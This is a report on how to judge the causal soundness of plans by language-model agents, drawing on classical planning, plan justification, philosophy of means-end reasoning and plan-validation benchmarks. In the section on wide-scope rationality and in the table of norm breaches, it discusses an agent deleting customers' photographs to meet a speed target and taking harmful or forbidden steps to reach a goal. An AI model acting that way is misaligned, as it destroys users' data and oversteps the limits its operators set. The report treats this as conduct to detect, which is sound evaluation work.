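# Causal soundness of action plans proposed by language-model agents

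## What makes an action in a plan a cause of its goal?

A plan is a sequence of actions that someone expects to bring about a goal. In this report, a plan is causally sound to the degree that its actions would have the effects claimed for them, those actions are necessary for the goal, and the planner chose them on adequate evidence. A plan can fall short on evidence even when the planner's beliefs happen to be true. The term "causal soundness" has no settled meaning in the research literature, but the first two conditions have exact definitions in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find sequences of actions. Those definitions predate language-model agents by decades.

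### How a language-model agent acts

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. It can describe an action but cannot perform one on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the scaffold, which gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or a database connection. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result, called the observation, to the text. The model continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is called the trace.

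Some of these actions change the world, such as deleting a log file. Others only gather information, such as reading the file, and some papers call these epistemic actions.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) adopts an older definition of an agent as a mapping from an interaction history (the calls made so far and the observations they returned) to the next call. Under this definition, a model that reasons for an hour and then prints a forty-step plan is an offline planner rather than an agent, because it has received nothing from the environment since the instruction. An online agent alternates between acting and observing.

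An offline planner has to predict the state of the world after every step, so a mistake about step three can invalidate everything that follows, but the whole plan can be checked before anything irreversible happens. An online agent, which chooses one action at a time, can look at the result of step three before it picks step four, but it can also take an early action that puts the goal out of reach. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent that can read the full task description and make enough calls can match any offline planner by working out the whole plan internally and then executing it. Many agents combine the two approaches by writing a rough plan and revising it as observations arrive.

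Whenever the agent picks an action, it makes a causal claim, stated or implied, that the action will produce a certain effect. Checking this claim exactly requires a description of the world in which the claim is either true or false.

### Planning tasks and valid plans

A planning task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. An action a is applicable in state s if γ(s, a) is defined, and γ(s, a) is then the state that results from doing a in s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is *executable* if each action aᵢ is applicable in state sᵢ₋₁ and produces the next state, sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). It is *valid* if it is executable and its final state sₙ is in G.

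Even a small world has too many states to list, so planners describe a state by the facts that hold in it. They describe an action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold for the action to be possible) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). All other facts stay the same. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the relations that can hold among them and the available actions, while the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

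They illustrate this with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. A version of that example, with the details filled in, will do for most of what follows. At the start the truck and the parcel are both in Paris, and a road joins Paris to London (the model ignores the Channel). The goal is that the parcel is in London. Three actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
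| Load the parcel in a city | parcel in that city; truck in that city | parcel in truck; parcel no longer in that city |
| Drive from one city to another | truck in the first city; road between the two | truck in the second city; truck no longer in the first |
| Unload the parcel in a city | parcel in truck; truck in that city | parcel in that city; parcel no longer in truck |

In PDDL the drive looks like this:

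```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The plan "load in Paris, drive to London, unload in London" is valid, which a reader can confirm by updating the list of facts after each step. A validator is a program that checks each action of a plan in the same way, using an explicit model of the world. Planning researchers call an *algorithm* sound if every plan it returns is valid, whereas causal soundness is a property of plans and is stricter than validity.

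### Causal links, and two ways to break them

A validator can establish that the parcel plan works without explaining why. Causal links provide the explanation. A causal link joins two actions through a fact that is an effect of one action (the producer) and a precondition of the other (the consumer). Austin Tate introduced causal links in 1977 for a planner named NONLIN. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991) simplified Tate's procedure into an algorithm that is sound, complete (it finds a plan if there is one) and systematic (it never examines the same partial plan twice).

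Algorithms of this family do *partial-order planning*, which means that they leave the order of two actions open until something forces a decision. They add two dummy actions, a *start* whose effects are the facts of the initial state and a *finish* whose preconditions are the goal. With those in place, the parcel plan has seven causal links:

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| start | parcel in Paris | load |
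| start | truck in Paris | load |
| start | truck in Paris | drive |
| start | road from Paris to London | drive |
| load | parcel in truck | unload |
| drive | truck in London | unload |
| unload | parcel in London | finish |

The planner finds these links by working backwards from Finish, which requires the parcel to be in London. Unloading the parcel there meets that requirement. Unloading requires the parcel to be in the truck and the truck to be in London. Loading puts the parcel in the truck, and driving brings the truck to London. Loading and driving require only facts that are true at the start, so every requirement is met.

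So far no link fixes the order of loading and driving, so the truck could leave before the parcel is on it. Driving would then make "truck in Paris" false, which loading needs to be true. Planners call an action a *threat* to a causal link if it deletes the fact the link depends on and the ordering so far allows it to fall between the link's producer and its consumer. They resolve the threat by placing the action before the producer or after the consumer. Here the producer is the start of the plan, and nothing can come before that, so driving has to come after loading. *A Flexible Coupling Approach to Multi-Agent Planning under Incomplete Information* (2015) contains almost the same case, a truck that may leave one city for another before loading, and resolves it with the same constraint. The order of load, drive, unload thus follows from the links. Once every precondition has a link and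 no link is under threat, any order that respects the constraints gives a valid plan.

If the plan leaves out the drive, it is not executable, because unloading in London requires the truck to be there and no action brings it there. This requirement is an unmet, or *open*, precondition, which *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) defines as a precondition that no causal link establishes. An agent might instead unload in Paris, where the truck already is. Each action would then be applicable, but the parcel would end up where it began, so the plan would be executable but not valid.

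Suppose instead that the plan keeps the drive to London but sends the truck back to Paris before unloading. Every precondition of the unloading has had a producer at some point, so this kind of mistake is easy to miss in a quick reading. But the return trip deletes "truck in London" between the drive that produced it and the unloading that needs it. The planner can fix this by putting the return trip after the unloading, but not by putting it before the outward trip, since the truck would not yet be in London. The resulting plan is valid, although the goal does not require the truck to return.

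### Steps the plan could do without

A valid plan can include an action that does nothing to achieve its goal. Suppose the truck also stops to refuel before it leaves Paris, and the model, like the one above, doesn't include fuel among the preconditions of driving. The four-step plan is valid and a validator will pass it, but the refuelling doesn't contribute to the delivery.

Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, call a step *well-justified* if removing it makes the plan incorrect, and "justified" has that meaning here. The loading, the drive and the unloading all pass this test, and the refuelling fails it. The test has some awkward cases, and Fink (1992), in *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, had already distinguished four kinds of justification to deal with them.

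A causal link is not enough to justify a step. If driving requires fuel and the truck starts with a full tank, refuelling has a causal link to driving because it produces a fact that driving needs, "the truck has fuel", but the stop is still useless. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) points out that a redundant step can have a causal link if its effect matches a later precondition, even where the fact already holds or a later action could supply it. A causal link is still necessary for justification in plans whose actions have the same effects in every state. The paper therefore defines a *required* causal link as one whose fact no other action before the consuming step could have supplied.

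In the changed model, the refuelling meets a weaker condition, which Fink and Yang call *backward justified*. A step is backward justified if, roughly, it is the last to establish a fact that the goal, or another backward-justified step, uses. In their example, someone pours hot water into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is backward justified because it is the last step to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot. The weaker condition is useful because a program can check it efficiently.

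Duplicated steps cause another difficulty. Suppose someone who wants a cup of hot water boils a kettle of cold water on the stove, pours the water into a cup and then microwaves the cup. Either heating step could be removed on its own, so neither is well-justified, but the plan fails if both are removed. Testing the plan by removing one step at a time will therefore classify both steps as useless, even though only one of them can be dropped.

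The same tests can also err in the opposite direction, by counting useless steps as justified when those steps depend on each other. Suppose the truck drives to London, back to Paris and to London again before it unloads. Each drive is well-justified, because removing it alone leaves a later action without its precondition. Yet the delivery still succeeds if the return trip and the second outward trip are removed together. Fink and Yang call a plan *perfectly justified* if no subset of its steps can be removed while still achieving the goal. They report a proof that finding such a plan inside a given one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. As a practical substitute, they use a greedy algorithm that removes one step, then repeatedly removes any steps that have become inapplicable, and finally checks whether the remaining plan still achieves the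 goal. This works in the truck example. Removing the return trip makes the second drive out of Paris inapplicable, because the truck is already in London, so the algorithm removes that drive too and recovers the original three-step plan.

All of these tests concern a step's place in one particular plan. The drive is indispensable to the plan that contains it, even though an aeroplane might carry the parcel to London just as well. Throughout, "needed for the goal" means that the plan containing the step needs it to reach the goal, even if another plan might not.

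An agent that picks one action at a time may never write down a plan, but one can still test the sequence of actions in its trace by removing some of them. Sreedharan and colleagues define justification for a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state, when actions can have several possible outcomes. They call an action required in a state if every course of events that leads from that state to the goal fails once the action is deleted. Their example is an automated daily planner that gets its user to the office and begins by ordering doughnuts. This seemingly absurd order is required if each of its possible outcomes supplies at least one fact that a later action uses. They acknowledge that the condition is very strong, and that a policy can reach its goal without any required actions. Their method also covers controllers whose choices depend on history, since these can be rewritten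 as rules over states. In theory this includes language-model agents, but nobody has a complete list of the states such an agent can encounter.

### A case with no formal model

The parcel example is simple because classical planning makes strong assumptions. Each action has a definite effect, the planner knows the initial state completely, and only the planner's actions change the world. Most tasks that people give language-model agents violate all three assumptions.

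In an invented example, a company tells an agent to cut a web page's load time from three seconds to under one. The agent proposes adding an index to a database table and restarting the web server. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table. This example has no PDDL file and no validator to run, but it still helps to separate four questions about the proposal.

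*Would the effect follow?* The index will shorten the load time if the page is slow because it waits for a query that searches that table by the indexed column, and if the database uses the index for that query. If the page is slow because of oversized images, the agent can create the index without error, but the load time will stay at three seconds and the causal claim behind the action will be false. The restart might free memory and help for a while, or it might empty the server's caches and make the next visits slower. A colleague's nightly script that rebuilds the table without the index would be a threat here too, because it would undo the gain before anyone measured it.

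*Is the step necessary for the goal?* If the index alone brings the page to 0.8 seconds, the restart is unnecessary, like the refuelling stop. If the index brings it only to 1.2 seconds and the restart accounts for the rest of the improvement, both are necessary. If either would be enough alone, the removal test oddly counts neither as necessary, as with the stove and the microwave.

*Does the agent have evidence for it?* The agent may have checked how the database executes the query and found that reading the whole table takes 2.4 of the three seconds. Or it may be relying on the general knowledge that slow pages often have slow queries, which is much weaker evidence that one information-gathering action would have improved. The index works equally well in both cases, so whether the agent has evidence is separate from whether the effect would follow. The question doesn't arise in classical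 planning, where the planner is given a description of the actions and takes it as true. How much evidence is adequate depends on how hard it is to check and how harmful a mistake would be, so it is a matter for the norms of means-end reasoning, which is reasoning from a goal to the actions that would achieve it.

*Did that reason drive the choice?* Suppose the trace contains the measurement, followed by a sentence giving it as the reason for the index. The model might have proposed an index whatever the measurement had been, since advice to add one is common in writing about slow websites. One test is to run the agent again with a measurement showing that the images are the problem. If it still proposes the index, the stated reason did not drive the choice. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a rationale a model generates need not reflect the computation behind its answer, and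 they give this as a reason to distrust persuasive explanations as evidence of planning ability.

Causal soundness, as used here, covers the first three questions. The fourth is about the agent rather than the plan. Two agents given the same measurement could propose the same index, one because of the measurement and the other out of habit, and their plans would be equally sound. If images were slowing down the next page, the difference would show up because the habitual agent would propose an index again.

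A plan can also reach its goal by luck while failing some of these questions. The agent may index the wrong table just as a backup job finishes and frees up the disk, so the page loads in 0.9 seconds for reasons unrelated to the index. Or it may guess the right table without looking. Similar accidents can happen in formal tasks, where Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a run may reach the goal after an illegal step. A success rate counts all these runs as successes. It also counts a run as a failure if the agent measured carefully and added the right index, but a surge in traffic then made the page too slow.

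## What does good means-end reasoning require?

A validator can judge a plan because someone has given it a description of the world. The agent that makes the plan usually has only beliefs, and some of them are wrong. It needs standards for choosing steps based on those beliefs, and for deciding when to gather more information before acting or when to give up. Philosophers worked out many of these standards for people, and AI researchers later built several into programs.

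### Taking the necessary means

The basic norm is the instrumental principle, which tells anyone who intends an end to intend the means as well. In that loose form it is too strong. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, offers a more careful version. Slightly simplified, it requires a person to intend M at a given time if, at that time,

1. she intends E,
2. she believes that E will happen only if M does, and
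3. she believes that M will happen only if she intends it.

Broome adds the third condition to handle cases in which the means will come about whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she must be awake at six to do so. She is going to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway, and rationality does not require her to intend it. An agent may also not need to intend the means yet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a new doctoral student need not already intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz has noted that, with all these conditions in place, strict breaches of the principle may be quite rare.

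The principle covers only *necessary* means, those without which the end will not happen. A *sufficient* means would bring about the end, but other means might too. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes a flight would get her there is not incoherent if she refuses to fly, since she may prefer to go by sea. Likewise, an agent whose goal is to speed up a slow web page, and which believes that either a database index or a cache would do it, can leave out the index without breaking the principle. It breaks the principle if it believes that only the index will work, keeps the goal, and never sets about adding the index. "Necessary" is therefore stricter than "justified", which describes a step that one particular plan needs. For choosing among sufficient means, Broome mentions a companion requirement to intend whatever one believes to be the best means.

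People rarely settle all their means at once. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which leave some questions open for later. Such plans are subject to a norm of *means-end coherence*, which requires an agent to fill in its plan as time goes by, with subplans at least as extensive as it believes the plan needs (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*). Someone who decides to read a certain book today can put off choosing whether to borrow or buy it, but only while the library or the bookshop is still open. The norm suits agents that choose one action at a time, because a gap in the plan counts as a fault only when time is running out to fill it.

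### Does a goal give a reason for the means?

The instrumental principle has two readings, which differ in how much the words "rationality requires" govern:

- *Narrow scope:* if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for it, you intend M.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he must kill his rival to do so. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. The wide reading only forbids him from having that intention and belief without also intending the killing, so he can also satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power or revising his belief about what staying in power requires.

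The difference matters most to anyone who thinks that rational requirements give people reasons, because the narrow reading would then let the ruler create a reason for murder just by wanting to keep his job. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and Broome, who credits the point to Bratman, finds it incredible. An end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not make it better. Broome also argues that the wide reading does not imply the narrow one. Bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but if Tom is a bachelor, it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried. Similarly, you can have a reason to (take the means if you intend the end), and intend the end, without having a reason to take the means.

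Raz thinks it would, because he holds that a reason to either drop the end or take the means is also a reason to do each. Broome objects that you can avoid hunger this afternoon by eating the food on the table or by killing yourself, but your reason to avoid hunger is no reason at all to kill yourself. This objection seems right to me, but it only blocks Raz's argument and doesn't show that his conclusion is false.

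The example blocks Raz's argument but does not show that rational requirements give reasons, and Broome is undecided about whether they do. He had earlier written that people "ought" to intend the necessary means, but he withdrew the word as careless. Piller (2013) argues in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that every version of the objection fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes difficulties with the wide reading. The reading treats all the ways of escaping incoherence as equally good, and they don't seem to be. A student who stops believing that the entrance exam is compulsory, just because she doesn't intend to sit it, has become coherent in a bad way. And if the ruler can change neither his ambition nor his belief, he can meet the requirement only by killing the rival. Together with the principle that people ought to take the necessary means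 to whatever they ought to do, this implies that he ought to kill the rival. Some philosophers reject that principle. Bratman has suggested instead that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern oneself, and no longer applies when someone cannot revise their ends.

Ends that an agent cannot change are less unusual for language-model agents, whose goals come from someone else's instructions. Suppose an agent must get a page to load in under one second and comes to believe that the only way is to delete the customers' photographs. Under the wide reading, the agent may stop and report that it found no acceptable way to meet the target. A test that scores every unfinished task as a failure penalizes that answer, and so in effect enforces the narrow reading.

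A means can also be bad when its end is good. The philosopher Ryan Millsap imagines Kenny, who has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. A means to a subgoal can thus prevent the agent from reaching the overall goal, much as an action in a plan can threaten a causal link.

### Coherence without evidence

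None of these norms requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is still coherent when he pours the petrol into his tonic.

Philosophers now separate *structural* rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, from *substantive* rationality, which is responding properly to reasons, including evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), we can tell that a person is incoherent from her attitudes alone, for example if she intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the entrance exam and does not intend to take it. To judge whether her intention to go is sensible, we also need to know what information she has about her chances, the costs and the career. Some philosophers, Broome among them, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence. In the theory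 of knowledge, though, most philosophers count a belief that ignores the evidence as irrational however well it fits the person's other beliefs.

The relevant evidence is what the agent has, or on some views could have, rather than everything that is true. In an example of Broome's, Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational for failing to respond to it, because she doesn't know it is there.

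For the slow web page, an agent can write "the database is the bottleneck, so I will add an index", add the index, and be coherent without ever having looked at the database. A reader can check the coherence by comparing the agent's sentences with its actions. To check the evidence, the reader has to search the earlier observations in the trace for one that supports the claim about the bottleneck. Causal soundness requires evidence but not coherence, so a perfectly coherent agent can produce a plan that is unsound in every respect.

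### What past success can support

*A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) uses an agent's own experience to define when the agent can judge that an action is a means to its goal. The definitions build on the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and are expressed in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about past and future. An action is an *instrument* for a result, relative to a particular agent and moment, if it has led to that result for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so again in the immediate future. It is an *excellent* instrument if it has also never failed, and a *better* instrument than its alternatives if it has succeeded more reliably.

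Success ratios are misleading when there are few trials. A novice who hits the bullseye with a first dart has a perfect record, so by the definition throwing darts is an excellent instrument for hitting bullseyes. Van Berkel and colleagues therefore allow thresholds, such as a minimum number of attempts or a minimum rate of success. They also suggest a limit on how far back to look, since a player's early misses are weak evidence of present skill. Ranking actions only against one another is also inadequate, because the best available action can still be a poor one. Buying a ticket is the best available instrument for winning the lottery, but it almost always fails. The expectation in the definition matters because past success never guarantees future success, so any judgement about how good an instrument is stays open to revision.

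The account doesn't fit language-model agents well. An agent that starts a new task may never have tried the action, in which case the action doesn't count as an instrument. Most of what the agent believes about indexes comes from text that people wrote. Van Berkel and colleagues recognise advice, hearsay and education as further sources of such judgements but leave them to future work.

Another problem, which more trials would not fix, is that the definitions count how often the result followed the action, even though it might have followed anyway. In an invented example, administrators have restarted a web server 100 times, always at three in the morning, when few people are using the site, and the page was fast afterwards 80 times. On comparable nights without a restart, the page was fast 78 times out of 100. Under the definitions, the restart is a good instrument, although it makes almost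 no difference. Elsewhere in their analysis, Van Berkel and colleagues say that actions contribute causally to an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without them, but they keep this idea separate from the notion of an instrument, which they regard as a practical one. An agent needs both ideas to decide whether the restart is worth doing.

### How much an action contributes

Decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, can put the comparison into one line. For an action a and a goal G,

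contribution of a = P(G if the agent does a) − P(G if the agent does not do a).

The word "does" matters because the formula compares what would happen if the agent intervened with what would happen if it did not, which can differ from how often G has accompanied a in the past. For the nightly restart, the contribution is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02.

Now take the index, again with invented numbers. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a slow query is delaying the page and a 0.4 chance that oversized images are. If the query is to blame, adding the index brings the load time under one second with probability 0.9. If the images are to blame, the index does nothing. Without any fix, the page has a 0.1 chance of meeting the target, because traffic might fall. So

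P(G if index) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

P(G if no index) = 0.1,

and the index contributes 0.48. This average covers two very different situations. The index contributes 0.8 if the query is the problem and nothing if the images are.

The formula also handles two cases that are difficult for the simpler principles. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but will probably never write the review, even if he accepts the commission. Accepting is a necessary means. If he has a 0.05 chance of finishing (an invented figure), accepting contributes only 0.05, whereas for the diligent Professor Dispatch it might contribute 0.95. Not everyone agrees that Procrastinate should therefore decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that, if Procrastinate ought to write the review and also ought to decline the commission, he cannot do everything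 he ought to do. Either way, the value of an early step in a plan depends on how likely the agent is to carry out the later ones. An agent that starts moving a database to a new server but is unlikely to finish may do more harm than one that never starts.

In the other case, the means is superfluous. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the pain. Drug 2 would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug that also relieves the pain. If the doctor gives both, Drug 2 is part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would have been just as comfortable without it. Drug 2's contribution is therefore zero, which matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conclusion that the doctor has no reason to give it.

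The formula's user must specify what the agent does instead of a. In the kettle and microwave example, each heating step contributes nothing if the other stays in the plan, but the whole result if the other is removed as well. Any measurement of a step's contribution must therefore state the alternative.

### When to look before acting

The agent could find out what is slowing the page by timing the query and the images separately. Whether it should depends on how much the answer is worth. Suppose meeting the target is worth 100 units, and either fix, adding the index or compressing the images, subtracts 10 units from that value. Compressing the images works as well when the images are the cause as adding the index does when the query is the cause. For now, the agent has time for only one fix.

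If it acts at once, its best choice is the index, with an expected value of 0.58 × 100 − 10 = 48. If it first makes a measurement that is always right, it will pick the correct fix and succeed with probability 0.9, for an expected value of 90 − 10 = 80. The measurement is worth making if it costs less than the difference, 32. Decision theorists call this difference the *value of information*. It shrinks when the measurement is less reliable or the agent is surer to begin with:

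| Chance that the query is to blame | Reliability of the measurement | Value of acting at once | Value of measuring first, before its cost | Most that the measurement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | always right | 48 | 80 | 32 |
| 0.6 | right 80% of the time | 48 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.95 | always right | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | right 80% of the time | 76 | 76 | 0 |

In the last row, the measurement is useless because no result could change the decision. Even if it suggested that the images were the cause, the query would still be the more likely cause, and the agent would add the index anyway.

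The value of a measurement depends on the stakes as much as on the agent's uncertainty. If a wrong guess also cost 500 units, perhaps because an important customer left, the third row's measurement would be worth 29 instead of 4. Measuring is worth less when actions have low costs, because the agent can try more than one. If it applies both fixes at an initial chance of 0.6, it can expect 90 − 20 = 70 without measuring anything, so even a perfect measurement is worth only 10. Trying several things at once is sometimes sensible, though the agent doesn't learn which of them worked.

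This partly answers how much evidence is adequate. An agent has enough when no further check it could make is worth the time and resources. Real agents seldom have such precise probabilities, but rough ones are often enough for this comparison. Reading a database's query plan, which shows how it runs a query, takes seconds and could redirect hours of work.

### How AI took over these norms

Means-end reasoning was among the first things AI researchers tried to automate. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. Its method, *means-ends analysis*, compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new subgoal. In the parcel example, the difference is between the parcel's current location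 and its destination, and driving reduces it. The parcel has to be in the truck first, so loading it becomes a subgoal. The programmers supplied the table that matched actions to differences, so the program never had to assess the evidence for those matches.

Thinking also takes time, which the calculation for the web page left out. Bratman, Israel and Pollack point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. In their design, the agent's existing plans limit how much it has to think. The design is an early *belief-desire-intention* architecture, which separately stores what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. One component proposes means to the ends the agent has already adopted, and another detects opportunities and dangers as the world changes. A filter then discards options that conflict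 with current plans, so the agent weighs only the few that remain. For instance, if the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, the filter rules out buying a book with cash but not with a credit card.

A filter this strict would make an agent ignore emergencies, so Bratman and colleagues add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent suspends part of a plan and reconsiders it. If the override is too sensitive, the agent wastes time on reconsiderations that leave the plan unchanged, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that should have altered the plan.

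David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes worth points appear and vanish. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast.

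In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque included the conditions for dropping a goal in their formal definition of commitment. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if it believes p is false now, has chosen that p become true later, and will keep that choice until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that follows this rule "fanatically committed". A milder version also lets the agent drop a goal when the reason for having it disappears.

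An agent breaks this rule if it keeps working towards a goal it believes is impossible, or if it gives up while it still believes success is possible. Like the coherence norms, the rule is limited because it refers only to what the agent believes. An agent that never checks whether its goal is achievable can pursue an impossible one forever without breaking the rule. A sensible standard also needs the evidence norm, so that the agent has to treat repeated failures as evidence that the goal is impossible.

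### Do the norms apply to language models?

A belief-desire-intention program stores its intentions in a part of memory that its designers can inspect. A language model has no such place that anyone designed, and some philosophers doubt that it has intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the system itself and not merely for the people who interpret it. He says that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning but isn't mistaken. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and samples from them, and on his view it neither endorses the result nor commits itself to it. He extends the argument to models that generate long chains of reasoning, since the same mechanism produces the chain. If he is right, a model that fails to take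 the necessary means has not been irrational in Broome's sense, because it had no end.

Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, however, and he accepts that people can judge a model's outputs against standards of correctness. He calls this "thin normativity", and it is enough for evaluating plans. An evaluator can use the agent's actions and observations to judge whether an index shortened the load time and whether anything in the trace supported choosing an index. The evaluator can take the goal from the user's instruction without assuming that the model has adopted it. The designers of belief-desire-intention systems similarly turned norms for people into specifications for machines.

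Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues apply this behavioural approach to language-model agents. They define each ability that developers claim for their agents as a property of the recorded actions, and ignore the model's written explanations. They define means-end reasoning as reaching the goal with a valid plan. They measure looking before acting by an *inspection rate*, the share of actions for which the agent checked the current state between its previous action and that one.

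Such measures are objective but coarser than the norms they stand for. For example, an agent can reach the goal by luck. A high inspection rate is good only if the checks could change what the agent does, and an agent that tracks the state accurately has no need to check when every action has a known and certain effect. The coherence norms are the hardest to turn into measures because they concern beliefs and intentions. An evaluator can use the agent's written plan as a stand-in for these, but a contradiction between plan and action does not prove what went on inside the model.

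On that basis, an evaluator could look for signs that an agent has violated each norm, in the agent's trace or in repeated runs. Most of these signs require judgement, and a single instance may have an innocent explanation.

| Norm | Observable sign of a breach |
|---|---|
| Take the means you believe necessary | The agent writes that a step is essential, keeps pursuing the goal and never attempts the step |
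| Fill in the plan in time | The agent reaches a deadline or an irreversible action with a needed later step still unplanned |
| Do not let the goal excuse bad means | The agent takes a harmful or forbidden step when it could have stopped and reported the obstacle |
| Do not let a subgoal defeat the goal | A step uses up or destroys something that the rest of the task needs |
| Hold causal beliefs on adequate evidence | The agent states a cause as fact when nothing in the instructions or observations supports it |
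| Do not generalise from too few trials | The agent treats a fix as reliable after one success |
| Choose actions that contribute | In repeated runs, the goal is reached as often without the action as with it |
| Look first when the answer is worth its cost | The agent skips a cheap check that could have changed a costly choice, or repeats checks that could change nothing |
| Keep a goal until it is achieved or impossible | The agent continues after its observations have ruled out success, or gives up while an untried route is in plain view |
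| Reconsider when the world calls for it | The agent carries on after an observation that contradicts its plan, or rewrites the plan at every step when nothing has changed |

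## Do agents' plans work when every step is checked?

A program can check one part of a plan's causal soundness by testing whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the goal holds at the end. Most other signs that an agent has broken a norm of means-end reasoning take judgement to spot. Researchers have run this kind of automatic check on language models since the early 2020s, and the results vary greatly with the model, the task and how the model has to answer.

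### How a validator runs a plan

The best-known validator for PDDL is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long presented in 2003. It takes a domain file, a task file and a plan, and updates the list of facts after each action, as in the parcel example. If a precondition fails, VAL stops and reports the step and the precondition. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues print a report of this kind for a task about two web servers, each with room for three "buckets" of traffic. Bucket 1 is on server 1, bucket 2 is on server 2 and bucket 3 is unassigned. The goal is to have all three on server 1 and to switch server 2 off. The model GPT-4o proposed four steps:

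| Step | What VAL changed |
|---|---|
| Take bucket 2 off server 2 | bucket 2 unassigned; load on server 2 falls from 1 to 0 |
| Put bucket 2 on server 1 | bucket 2 on server 1; load on server 1 rises from 1 to 2 |
| Put bucket 3 on server 1 | bucket 3 on server 1; load on server 1 rises from 2 to 3 |
| Switch off server 2 | server 2 no longer online |

The goal then held, so the plan was valid. A plan that begins by switching off server 2 fails at step 1 because the load on server 2 is 1 and must be 0, as the report shows.

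The point where a plan first fails can be a poor guide to how wrong it is. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, examine a plan that the model Qwen-Coder wrote for Blocksworld, a classic planning domain in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The plan's first step takes block A off block C, but A isn't on C, so the plan validator VAL rejects the plan before any step runs. Yet swapping the letters A and B throughout and deleting two steps produces the shortest possible plan.

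### PlanBench and the scrambled names

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, made validation a common test of language models. The model reads a planning task in English and writes a plan, and a validator checks the plan. Early models often wrote plans that looked plausible but failed the check.

The models did even worse on a variant with scrambled names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) explains that this variant replaces the original names with misleading words, so that a model has only the logical structure to go on. Scrambling makes no difference to a classical planner, because its search doesn't depend on what the facts are called. Some early language models could not solve a single scrambled task, which suggested that they relied more on the familiar meaning of words such as "stack" than on the stated preconditions.

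The same paper gives a general reason to expect long plans to contain errors. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all of a 100-step plan right about 36.6% of the time. By the same calculation, a model must get about 99.93% of steps right to succeed on half its 1,000-step plans. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Either assumption may be false for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

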